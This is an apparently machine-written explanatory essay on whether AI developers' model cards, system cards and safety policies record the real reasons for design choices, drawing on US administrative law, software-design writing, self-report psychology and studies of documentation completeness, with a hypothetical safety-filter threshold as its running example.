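# Reasons given before and after the decision in AI developers' documentation

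## What does it mean for a document to give the real reason for a design choice?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often publish reasons for their design and release decisions, such as why a chatbot refuses certain requests or why they thought a model was safe enough to sell. Outsiders usually read these reasons after the company has decided. They may be the reasons people had when they made the decision, or someone may have supplied them later to defend it or to complete a template. Readers outside the company may not be able to tell which.

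### The documents

A model card is a structured document on a trained model's intended use, evaluation results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as one or two pages that a model's developers write for engineers, policymakers and the people the model affects. Their template explicitly calls for reasons, including why the developers chose a particular decision threshold. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations.

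A system card is a long report on a deployed system's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards, which the developer usually publishes at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, runs to more than 200 pages and covers topics ranging from biological-weapons tests to the breadth of the company's safety filters. Developers sometimes update a system card after publishing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log with six entries from the first four weeks.

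A behaviour specification is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave, including what they should refuse and whose instructions take priority. Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the company's specification, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) names humans as the Spec's primary audience. Anthropic wrote its counterpart, Claude's constitution, primarily for Claude itself, and included the reasons for the values in it.

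A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. These policies guide the companies' staff and tell the public what to expect. For example, OpenAI reports that its framework required safeguards on GPT-6 Astra even for use inside the company. Developers sometimes revise these commitments. A silent revision is a material change that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify.

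### One threshold, four accounts

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot with a safety filter, a small separate model that scores from 0 to 1 how likely each request is to be seeking help with a biological weapon. The chatbot refuses every request that scores at or above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the filter catches 94 of 100 harmful test requests and blocks 1 in 100 harmless biology questions. With a threshold of 0.3, it catches 99 of the harmful requests and blocks 8 in 100 of the harmless questions.

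On 3 March the team picks 0.3 because six missed requests in a hundred are too many and the May release date leaves no time to retrain the filter. With two more months, the team would have retrained it and kept 0.6.

Those are the operative reasons, meaning the considerations that helped to produce the decision, so that without them it might have been different. Without the six misses, the team would have picked 0.6, and without the deadline, it would have retrained. Applying this test means judging what people would have done in circumstances that never arose, which is hard for outsiders and sometimes for the team itself. Members of a real team may also have different reasons for the same choice. If three worry about weapons and two about the date, there may be no single correct explanation of why the team made it.

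Now suppose that four accounts of the choice exist.

| Account | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memo to the team | 1 March | 0.6 misses too many harmful requests, and there is no time to retrain |
| Draft system card, from the minutes | 20 May | The same two considerations |
| Draft system card, from memory | 20 May | Outside biosecurity experts advised a low threshold |
| Press statement | 20 May | Users asked for a stricter filter |

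The experts did give that advice, but they gave it in April, a month after the team had chosen. The press officer knows that nobody asked the users anything.

The memo is an ex ante justification, a reason given before the decision is fixed, when it can still change the outcome. A colleague could have answered it by finding a better filter or arguing for a later release. Enni and Assent (2021) built a documentation method on this principle in *Learning by Design*. Developers answer eight design questions and record the rationale for each choice while they are still designing the model. Enni and Assent compare the result to the preregistration of an experiment and contrast their method with model cards, which document finished models.

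The minutes of the 3 March meeting are a contemporaneous record, meaning one made at the time of the decision, with a date others can check. The first draft of the system card is based on those minutes. It is a reconstruction, meaning an account written after the decision and meant to report the operative reasons, and it reports them correctly.

The author who works from memory is also trying in good faith to reconstruct the team's reasons, but gets them wrong. The experts did give sensible advice, but it did not influence the decision because the team had not yet received it. The account is therefore a post hoc rationalization, which is a reason that someone gives after a decision and presents, honestly or not, as having influenced it when it did not.

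It does matter for the press statement, which is a pretext, meaning a stated reason that its author knows was not the real one. Because the press officer wrote the statement after the decision, it is also a post hoc rationalization.

American administrative law uses "post hoc rationalization" more broadly. Brandes (2026) recounts in *Record Sufficiency* that the Supreme Court in 2020 limited judges to the grounds an agency invoked when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones, so a court can reject a new reason under that rule even if it is true. The narrower sense, which also requires that the reason played no part in the decision, suits the question of whether a developer's account is accurate.

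### Early reasons can be false and late ones true

A reason can be a pretext even if it was written down before the decision. Suppose the team leader decides alone and wants 0.3 because a strict filter makes good publicity. She would choose it whatever the tests showed, but on 1 March she writes a memo about missed requests because that will read better. The memo's date and figures are correct, but the reason it gives is still a pretext. The decision may also have been made before the meeting that records it. If she made up her mind in February, the 1 March memo is too late to be an ex ante justification, even if it predates the minutes.

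The accurate draft of 20 May, by contrast, gives the real reasons, even though it was written eleven weeks after the choice. But a reader who has only the two drafts from that day cannot tell which one was based on the minutes.

A real filter raised much the same issue in 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with filters that handed most biology and chemistry requests to an older, less capable model. The launch post cited the danger that well-resourced attackers would use the model for risky biological research. It also gave the plainer reason that the company wanted to release the model as early as it safely could, and was willing to accept filters that were too broad. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gave both reasons again, and added that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

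That addition is valuable because readers need to know what the company would otherwise have done to test whether a reason was operative. On this account, the company accepted a broad filter so that it could release early. A statement that mentioned only the danger of misuse would have been true but would have left out the wish to release early. Anthropic's later conduct also fits this account. In the company's own testing, the August update cut biology-related handovers by about 85%, as one would expect if haste had made the first filter so broad. Still, the company that made the choice published both posts afterward. Their agreement is some evidence that the stated reasons were operative, and weaker evidence that there were no others.

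### Explanation and justification

Someone who asks "Why is the threshold 0.3?" may want an explanation, which tells them how the choice came about, or a justification, which tells them why it is acceptable. Papers differ on how the two are related. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as a part of justification, which adds an argument that the decision was right. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) separates them, with an explanation covering how and why an act occurred and a "mere justification" covering only whether it was permissible.

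For developers' documents, it is more useful to treat explanation and justification as separate, because a company can easily have one without the other. "We had no time to retrain the filter" explains the choice of 0.3 well but does little to justify it. A good justification might be that a missed request could help somebody build a weapon, whereas a wrongly blocked one delays a student by a few minutes. That argument would be just as good if nobody on the team had ever thought of it, so a reader cannot identify rationalizations by looking for weak arguments. Someone who writes a reason at leisure, already knowing the outcome, may well produce a stronger one than the team had. "Justification" has the same sense in "ex ante justification". The memo's author argues that 0.3 is acceptable, but this doesn't establish whether the argument influenced anyone.

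*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* argues that people may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified. Explanations also have a practical use. Enni and Assent advise developers to write down when a limited computing budget determined their choice of model, so that others can reconsider the choice if the budget grows. The same goes for deadlines. An engineer who reads next year that the team ran out of time will know that 0.3 was a stopgap, but may never revisit it if the documentation mentions only biological weapons.

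### What a reader can check from the document

Brandes, an independent researcher, argues that the record of a decision must be true if someone who was not there is to use it. That reader should also be able to explain the decision, see its limits, derive it again and challenge it, using only the record and the items it cites. He distinguishes four properties that people tend to confuse.

Conformance means that the record fits its format. The fields for the threshold, the decider, the date and the reason are all filled in, and the dates do not contradict one another. Software can check this from the document alone. Completeness is a similar measure, the share of expected items that a document fills in. Neither measure shows that the entries are true, since an author can fill every field with falsehoods. A format check may not even require every field to be filled. One that Brandes tried accepted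 a record with the rule and the reasons left blank.

Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use. "We set the threshold to balance safety and usefulness" is inadequate because it would fit a threshold of 0.1 as well as one of 0.9. No general-purpose software check can reliably tell such a formula from an answer, so a person has to judge adequacy, but that person needs only the document and what it cites. An adequate entry can be short. In their sample card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues report results at a threshold of 0.5 and add, in one line, that all four error rates there lie between 0.04 and 0.14. Anyone can compare that line with the charts on the same card.

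The merits of a decision concern whether it was right. A true and adequate record may describe a bad decision, as in an example Brandes constructed. An automated system applies a rule about changes to a clinical trial after enrolment has begun, but the change in question came before the trial started. The record contains both dates, so a careful reader can find the mistake. Brandes holds that the merits cannot be checked from the record, which seems slightly too strong given his own example, because a reader can catch a misapplied rule if the record is true. But a reader can't tell from the record whether the rule was a good one, just as no one could tell from a record of the filter decision whether six missed requests in a hundred are too many.

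A record gives the real reasons for a decision if it has fidelity, meaning that it states the grounds on which the deciders actually acted. Brandes also counts timing as part of fidelity, since in practice a faithful record is one that the deciders make when they decide, but the accurate draft of 20 May is a reason to keep fidelity and timing separate. Nobody can establish fidelity from the document alone, because any procedure that uses only the record must give the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. To illustrate this, Brandes took the record of a split decision about a data label and rewrote the dissent as agreement. The altered record passed all his mechanical checks and read as an adequate account. Only a log that the decider had not written could expose the change.

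When they introduced model cards, Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that public information about today's largest developers rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. They want outside auditors to see governance records and interview staff. In the filter case, an auditor would need only the minutes of 3 March and the date on the experts' letter, but the company holds both.

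## Does it matter whether the reason was written before or after the decision?

When someone sues an American government agency over a decision, judges usually disregard reasons that officials add later, even true ones. Two software engineers have given nearly the opposite advice about design documents. They recommend writing the tidy explanation that helps readers most, even if the work didn't happen that way. Some people would go further and say that the quality of a justification doesn't depend on when someone thought of it.

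### The rule for government agencies

The American rule comes from a dispute over shares. In the late 1930s, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, was considering plans to reorganise a utility holding company, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. The SEC found no fraud, but it would approve a plan only if the managers gave up those shares at cost plus 4% interest. Other holders could convert theirs into stock in the new company. The SEC said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

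In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those precedents did not forbid the purchases. The SEC also argued in court that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule. The judges agreed that it could have relied on such considerations, but it had not done so when it made its decision, and they would judge it by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

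The Court would not accept the new reason, even if it was a good one, because Congress had given this policy judgement to the SEC. Judges who upheld the order on a policy ground that the SEC had never adopted would be making that judgement for it. For the same reason, the rule does not normally apply to lower courts' rulings. An appeals court has the power to supply the right reason itself, so it affirms a correct ruling even if the judge below gave a bad one.

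In the next important case, an official gave no reasons for his decision. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane highway that would destroy 26 of the 342 acres of Overton Park in Memphis. Federal law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and neither of his announcements explained why there was none. The government then produced affidavits written for the lawsuit. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, Marshall (1971) dismissed them as "post hoc" rationalizations and sent the case back for a review of the full record the Secretary had before him when he decided.

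Marshall allowed some later explanations. If the record did not show how the Secretary had reasoned, the trial court could ask officials to testify, or could accept findings written afterward as long as it viewed them critically. But if officials had made findings at the time of the decision, a court should question them about their thinking only on a strong showing of bad faith, so making a record at the time protects officials from such questioning in other cases.

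The fullest defence of the rule came in 2020, in a case about the ending of DACA, a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, had ended the programme in 2017 on the sole ground that it was illegal. A trial court found her explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to write a better one. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place and issued a memo with further grounds, including that doubts about the programme's legality justified ending it even if it was lawful, and that the government should show it would enforce immigration law.

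In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, Roberts (2020) explained that Nielsen could lawfully either elaborate on Duke's ground or make a new decision for any reasons she liked, as long as she followed the procedures for one. Because she chose to elaborate, the Court disregarded every ground that Duke had not given.

The U.S. Supreme Court said this strictness serves several purposes. If an agency has to decide again before it can rely on new reasons, the public can respond to them fully and promptly. People can also be more confident that reasons given at the time of a decision are not just "convenient litigating" positions. Late reasons also force opponents and judges to keep responding to a changing explanation. Nielsen's reasons came nine months after the decision, when three courts had already found fault with the original explanation. Justice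 Kavanaugh objected that the principle restrained lawyers in court, not the agencies themselves, but the majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker".

The Court did not need to find that Nielsen's reasons were insincere, or that Duke had never privately shared them. Eidelson, in the *Yale Law Journal*, reads the case as part of a turn towards political accountability, in which the Court also came to disfavour pretexts and explanations that shift responsibility elsewhere. This accountability argument applies to AI developers better than the one in *Chenery* does. No legislature has entrusted developers with policy judgements that courts must leave to them, but customers and the public may still want a company to commit itself to a reason while they can still respond to it.

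The rule has had critics from the start. Justice Black, dissenting in *Chenery* with two colleagues, thought that the SEC had made its reasons clear enough and that the Court was only asking for more words. Later events partly supported him. The SEC "recast its rationale", reached the same result and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947. Justice Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent, wrote the opinion. The first ruling delayed the managers' defeat by four years and gave everyone else a public statement of the SEC's actual policy, which they could read and attack.

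A recent case raised the same doubt about making an agency repeat a decision needlessly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told makers of flavoured e-cigarettes that their marketing plans would be critical, then rejected applications without considering the plans. It argued that this made no difference, because it had since read and rejected nearly identical plans from other companies. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) called the *Chenery* rule a "now-bedrock principle", but admitted that the rule is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires judges to consider whether an error did any harm. The Court left largely open how to resolve this tension. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of the ruling, an agency may not need to decide again if its error did not affect the decision, but showing that it would have reached the same result is not necessarily enough.

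Nicholas Bagley, a law professor, argues in Notice & Comment's *A Small Step to a Better APA* that judges could forgive more errors without making agencies much more careless. He reasons that officials have other reasons to do the job properly and would be foolish to count on a lawyer rescuing a bad decision years later. If he is right, the rule does less to discipline officials than its defenders may hope.

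The rule doesn't bind private developers, because the statute behind these cases provides for review of "each authority of the Government of the United States", and an AI company isn't one. Apart from any duties under other statutes, a company can give one reason for its filter threshold in May and a better one in July, and no court will send the decision back. The purposes behind the rule may still give readers good reason to discount the July explanation.

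### Faking a rational design

*A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) starts from the observation that nobody designs software rationally, in the sense of deriving each step from a clear statement of what the system must do.

Parnas and Clements list seven obstacles to building a system in the ideal way. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Designers learn many of the relevant facts only while building, and when they have to backtrack they save as much finished work as they can, which distorts the result. No one can keep all the details in mind. Circumstances outside the project change, and people make mistakes. Designers also bring favourite ideas from earlier projects, and sometimes they reuse software written for another purpose because it is cheaper. Parnas and Clements doubt that anyone has ever built a system in the ideal way. They say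 that even the small examples in textbooks show what the author wishes he had done.

Their remedy is to write the documents that a rational team would have produced. The team first writes down what the software must do, then how it divides into parts, how those parts connect and how each works inside. If a fact is missing, the team marks the gap in the document. When someone finds a mistake, the team corrects it in that document and in every later one that depends on it. The team should also write up changes made after delivery as though they had been part of the original design.

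Parnas and Clements defend deliberately leaving some of the history out of software documentation by comparing it to mathematics. A mathematician's first proof is often tortuous, and the published proof is a simpler one that somebody found later. Readers don't mind, because they want to know whether the theorem is true. Likewise, people who read software documentation want to understand the program, not relive its discovery.

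Maintainers, who have to change the software years later, benefit most. They can look up which parts a change will affect and find each fact in one place. New programmers depend less on the memories of old staff. Parnas and Clements give the example of a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a military aircraft. Such documents usually go unread once coding starts, but testers were still using this one to choose tests many years after the software entered service.

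Applied to the chatbot filter, their method might produce a document that opens by requiring the filter to catch at least 99 of 100 harmful test requests and derives the threshold of 0.3 from that requirement, even though nobody on the team ever stated it. An engineer replacing the filter would still find the requirement useful, because it sets a target for the new one.

Parnas and Clements object to documentation written as an afterthought, so they are not defending writing the rationale in the week of the release. They argue that people who write near the end of a project have lived with the system so long that they take its major decisions for granted and record only small details. In their own method, the team designs by writing the documents, and no decision counts as made until it is in them.

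They also make it a policy to record every alternative the team considered and why it was rejected. In the filter case, one entry would say that the team considered retraining the filter and keeping 0.6, but rejected this because of the May release date. The release date is an operative reason, so even a largely idealised document would preserve the fact most likely to be missing from a polished system card.

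### Judging a justification on its merits

A more radical objection to the courts' approach is that the origin of a justification is irrelevant. Rejecting an argument because of where it came from is a well-known fallacy. On this view, the danger of biological weapons may justify a low threshold even if the company thought of that argument after setting the threshold.

*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) defines "design publicity" as communicating what people need to know to judge whether decisions made by or with an algorithm are justified. It says developers should disclose the goal, how they translated it into something measurable, and how well the system performs. They should also give evidence that the operator applies the same rules to everyone.

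Their example is a stadium that scans faces at the gate to keep out terrorists. The goal is to prevent an attack without excessive disruption. The vendor might translate this goal into training the system to make as few errors as possible, counting a terrorist let in and an innocent fan turned away as equally bad. Security experts could reply that missing a terrorist is far worse. Others could object to the vendor's definition of fairness, or point to racial bias in the database of faces. None of these arguments depends on whether the vendor weighed the two errors before building the system or only when somebody asked.

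Loi and colleagues want the stated goals to be the ones that guided the designers and the people who chose to use the system, because otherwise nobody can properly hold those people to account. They would therefore reject an invented goal, however attractive, even though their scheme gives the merits view much of its practical content.

The merits view works best when readers can check the justification for themselves. Anyone with the training can verify a polished proof line by line, regardless of how the mathematician found it. Outsiders can't check a claim that a filter performs well in the same way, because they see only the results that someone chose to report.

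### Choosing the measure afterwards

Suppose the team replaces its filter and wants to show that the new one is better. It has five independent metrics, each with a 20% chance of looking favourable by luck if the new filter is no better than the old one. If the team chooses one metric in advance, a filter that is no better passes 20% of the time. If the team chooses after seeing all five results, such a filter passes whenever at least one metric looks favourable, which happens about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). With ten metrics, the figure is 89%.

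To see how much a reader loses, suppose also that a truly better filter would look better on each metric 80% of the time.

| What the reader learns | Chance if the filter is no better | Chance if it is better |
|---|---|---|
| The one metric chosen in advance is favourable | 20% | 80% |
| At least one of five is favourable | 67% | Over 99% |
| Exactly one of five is favourable | 41% | 0.6% |

A reader who starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely should be 80% confident in the new filter if it succeeds on a metric the team chose in advance, but only about 60% confident if the team picked its best result from five. If the team reports all five results and only one is a success, the reader should conclude that the filter is almost certainly no better, because a useless filter is 64 times as likely as a good one to produce that pattern.

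Real metrics often overlap. If all five always moved together, picking among them wouldn't help the team, and the chance of a lucky success would stay at 20%. With partial overlap, the chance would normally be between 20% and 67%.

This can happen without dishonesty. A writer explaining the choice of filter in May will naturally mention the most persuasive result available. Verbal reasons have a similar problem, although they don't come with neat probabilities. When a project involves many considerations, someone can nearly always find a respectable one that favours what the company did, so a good reason is weak evidence that the company decided well.

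The arithmetic supports the courts' suspicion of late reasons, but it doesn't make the date decisive. If the team fixes the metric in advance, as scientists do in preregistration, it can't later choose the one with the best result. Readers can also correct for that choice if the team publishes all five results, even in a report written long after the decision.

### Do people know their own reasons?

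Some psychology experiments suggest that people are less reliable at explaining their own actions than they think. An honest reconstruction written after the decision may therefore not be good enough, though a developer might argue that it is because its staff know why they did what they did.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. From left to right, the pairs attracted 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explaining their own behaviour often work out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would, rather than remembering a mental process.

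In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the switches, even counting suspicions they voiced only later. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Raters found the reasons for these choices no less specific, certain or emotional than the reasons for real ones, which suggests that rationalizations are hard to spot from their wording.

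Both findings have limits. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, point out that the shoppers may have compared the stockings one after another and favoured the latest pair when they saw no difference. Position would then have affected the choice only indirectly, and the shoppers would have been less wrong to deny its effect. Some of the other evidence in the 1977 paper is weaker. In one experiment, people with insomnia reportedly fell asleep faster after taking a dummy pill they believed would keep them alert, and then denied that the pill had played any part. Kellogg and Baron had tried to repeat that experiment in 1975 and found the opposite effect on sleep.

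The card trick has held up better, but its result depends on how people are questioned. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the trick and had a trained interviewer help participants describe some of their choices in detail. With that help, people detected 80% of the switches.

An engineering team may still know why it chose a threshold. Picking a face takes seconds and matters little, whereas a team argues for days and leaves messages behind. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argues that people accurately report what they are attending to while they work, and go wrong mainly when asked afterwards about causes they never attended to. On that view, the 1 March memo about missed requests and the deadline is fairly trustworthy if its author was sincere. The account written from memory in May is much less trustworthy, and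 its author's confidence is little evidence that it is accurate.

### Expecting to explain

The timing of a demand for reasons may also affect the decision. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the experiments. In one, Tetlock gave students the evidence in a murder case. Students normally gave too much weight to what they read first, and they still did so if they learned only after reading that they would have to justify their verdict. Those who knew before reading did not show this bias. In other experiments, people who committed to an opinion before learning that they would have to justify it put their effort into defending it.

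This is a strong argument for asking for reasons before the decision, because a developer who expects to justify a release may make a better decision about it. But Lerner and Tetlock found that the benefit depends on the audience. People think most self-critically when they don't know the audience's views and believe that it is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and cares more about how they decide than about the outcome. If they already know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift towards it. The readers of a system card don't fit this description well, since everyone at the company knows that they hope to read that the model is safe. Some experiments also found that people who expected to explain themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details.

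Most of these participants were students making judgements with few consequences, and the review did not pool their results into a single estimate. The effect may be larger or smaller in a company with billions of dollars at stake.

Requiring early reasons can also change what people write down. Brandes cites Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners about keeping records for accountability. Most of those who had noticed changes in their organisation welcomed them, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records, or falsifying them.

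### When a reconstruction is enough

Parnas and Clements were writing for maintainers, and the Supreme Court was deciding whether to uphold an agency's action, so their positions conflict little. An account written after the decision is good enough if readers can check what they need from it without relying on what the team was thinking. An engineer can use it to repair the filter, a teacher can use it to explain the design, and a biologist can use the published error rates to argue that blocking 8 in 100 harmless questions is too many. Readers can also learn from results selected afterwards if the company reports everything it measured. For maintenance, the account should still include the alternatives the team rejected and constraints such as the May deadline.

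Without independent evidence of what happened at the time, a reconstruction is not enough to answer questions about the company's conduct, such as whether a bad test result could have stopped the release, how a mistake came about, and who should answer for it. It is also not enough to forecast what the company will do. Suppose a rival launches a chatbot that refuses far fewer biology questions. Someone who has read only that the threshold exists to prevent biological weapons would expect the company to keep it at 0.3, while someone who has read the 1 March memo would expect the company to return to 0.6 as soon as it has retrained the filter.

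## How much do model cards and system cards say about reasons?

Model cards contain very few reasons for design choices, partly because their templates seldom include questions about reasons. Some large companies publish longer system cards that do contain reasons, though often only in a clause. Most research on these documents measures completeness, so it shows very little about whether a stated reason actually led to the decision.

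### What the templates ask for

The model card template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has 25 items, counting every prompt in their summary and three sections that have no prompts. In four of these items, developers are supposed to explain why they chose the groups and conditions they report on, the performance measures, the evaluation datasets and any decision threshold.

Alternatives are mentioned only in the item on performance measures, where developers should explain why they chose those measures over others. No item covers who made a decision. The closest is the item on which person or organisation developed the model, which is there partly so that readers can look for conflicts of interest.

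That count slightly understates the attention to reasons, because the guidance around the prompts also mentions them. Mitchell and colleagues want the section on intended use to convey why the model exists, and they recommend that developers of classifiers explain which kinds of error they prioritised and why. They also want a section on the ethical considerations that went into development. In one of their two sample cards, for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, that section gives a reason for a design decision. It says the classifier ignores a user's history "because of privacy considerations".

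Still, three of the four explicit questions are about how the developer tested the model. In the filter example, the team would have to justify the threshold of 0.3, but it could answer every prompt without mentioning the May release date or the option of retraining.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a longer list, with 100 indicators that researchers at Stanford and other universities use to score large AI developers. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) revised the indicators heavily for the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Going by the one-line definitions, two indicators cover purpose, one for generating synthetic training data and the other for each method of processing data. No indicator covers which alternatives the developer rejected or who made a particular decision. Two come close to covering who decided, because they deal with how the developer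 organises its staff and whether some body reviews the model before deployment, but an organisation chart only shows who could have made a decision.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) drew up another list, based on an earlier edition of the index and the European Union AI Act's documentation requirements. They say it has 23 subsections, but their table lists 36. The subsections range from the model's release date to its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards), but none covers the developer's reasons for its decisions.

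| List | Items | Ask why | Ask about alternatives | Ask who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues' template | 25 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Transparency index, 2025 edition | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mamirov and colleagues' framework | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The item about alternatives is also one of the four "why" items, so 6 of the 161 items call for a reason and the other 155 call only for facts. A developer could score very well on any of these lists without explaining why it released a model.

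### How much developers fill in

The first large counts date from 2022 and cover Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) found that 21,902 of the site's 55,280 models, about 40%, had a card with anything in it. Two of the researchers then sorted a random sample of 378 cards by hand, checking whether the text under each heading matched the heading. Just over half of the cards had a section on intended use, but 31% had the heading with nothing beneath it. Only one card (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations, which is one of the few places in the template where a developer might volunteer a reason.

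Three months later, Hugging Face had 74,970 models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 32,111 that had cards, using keywords to detect each section. Of these cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact. Sections on limitations and evaluation were more common among the 100 most downloaded models, at 39% and 47% respectively.

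Liang and colleagues also used software to group the sentences in four of the sections by topic. In the training sections, the main topics were the settings, the data and the procedure. These details help someone repeat the work, but they are not reasons for doing it that way. The method finds only common topics, so some cards may have contained reasons that were too rare to form a topic.

These figures are now out of date. By 2026, Hugging Face had more than 2.9 million public models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 that had been downloaded more than 100 times. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, including its data and licences. Erfan and colleagues used an open-source tool to generate one for each model from its public page, then measured how many fields the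 tool filled.

On average, the tool filled 19.5% of the fields for model-card information. It found datasets for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. But the average overall score was 54 out of 100, partly because the tool gives credit for things like a serial number, which every inventory has.

The 19.5% figure probably understates what the cards contain. The tool recorded no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, yet other researchers who read cards by hand regularly find intended uses stated. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

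Their most useful result for judging completeness is that the model description field had an entry in 99.99% of the inventories, but only 211 of them, or 0.22%, had anything more than placeholder text. Some of that may also be due to the tool. Either way, counting filled fields would suggest that nearly every model had a description, when almost none of the inventories contained one.

Mamirov and colleagues graded 100 Hugging Face model cards on how deeply they covered 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation results and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's workings. They also found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so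 any keyword search is likely to miss some sections.

None of these studies looked for reasons directly. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) came closer in *Model Cards Revisited*. They read 26 guidelines on AI ethics, three documentation frameworks and three earlier studies of model cards, and derived 43 things that a model's documentation should cover. One is the trade-offs the developer made between competing goals, such as accuracy and fairness. Explaining a trade-off means saying what the developer gave up and why, so looking for such explanations is a good test of whether a card gives reasons. They then read ten model cards, and they report that the guidelines often discuss trade-offs, "but model cards never do".

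Five of the ten cards were among 22 that earlier studies had praised, and the other five were for models popular on Hugging Face in early 2025. The sample should therefore have favoured good documentation, but it is small. Even if a quarter of all cards discussed trade-offs, there would be about a 6% chance that none of ten randomly chosen cards did. The result is decent evidence that few cards discuss trade-offs, but only weak evidence that none do.

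### What the transparency index found

Hugging Face hosts work by hobbyists and students as well as companies, so its averages are a poor guide to the largest developers. The transparency index covers these developers directly. In its 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies, each on one flagship model. Seven companies prepared reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected public information with some help from an AI agent.

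Two researchers then judged independently whether each company had disclosed enough to satisfy each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, so the maximum is 100. Before the scores became final, companies could dispute them or disclose more, and this stage raised the average score by almost ten points.

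The final average was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined, but the two averages are not directly comparable because only 9 of the 100 indicators are unchanged, 55 are new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for. Stanford University (2025) asks readers to interpret the fall "with this change in criteria in mind".

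Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although its new score of 66 is among the highest. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), whose latest edition is from December 2025.

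The index's findings on safeguards are the most relevant to reasons. Eight of the 13 companies list the safeguards they added in the later stages of training, but only five specify which risk each safeguard addresses. Wan and colleagues point out that without that link, it is difficult to determine "why a mitigation was implemented". Even with the link, a reader learns only what a safeguard is for. The company in the filter example could satisfy the indicator by linking its filter to biological weapons, without explaining why it chose 0.3 over 0.6.

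Only three companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) publish evaluations of how well their safeguards work, and no company publishes enough for outsiders to repeat those tests. So if a company justifies a release by saying that its safeguards are effective, in most cases readers cannot check even the factual part of that reason.

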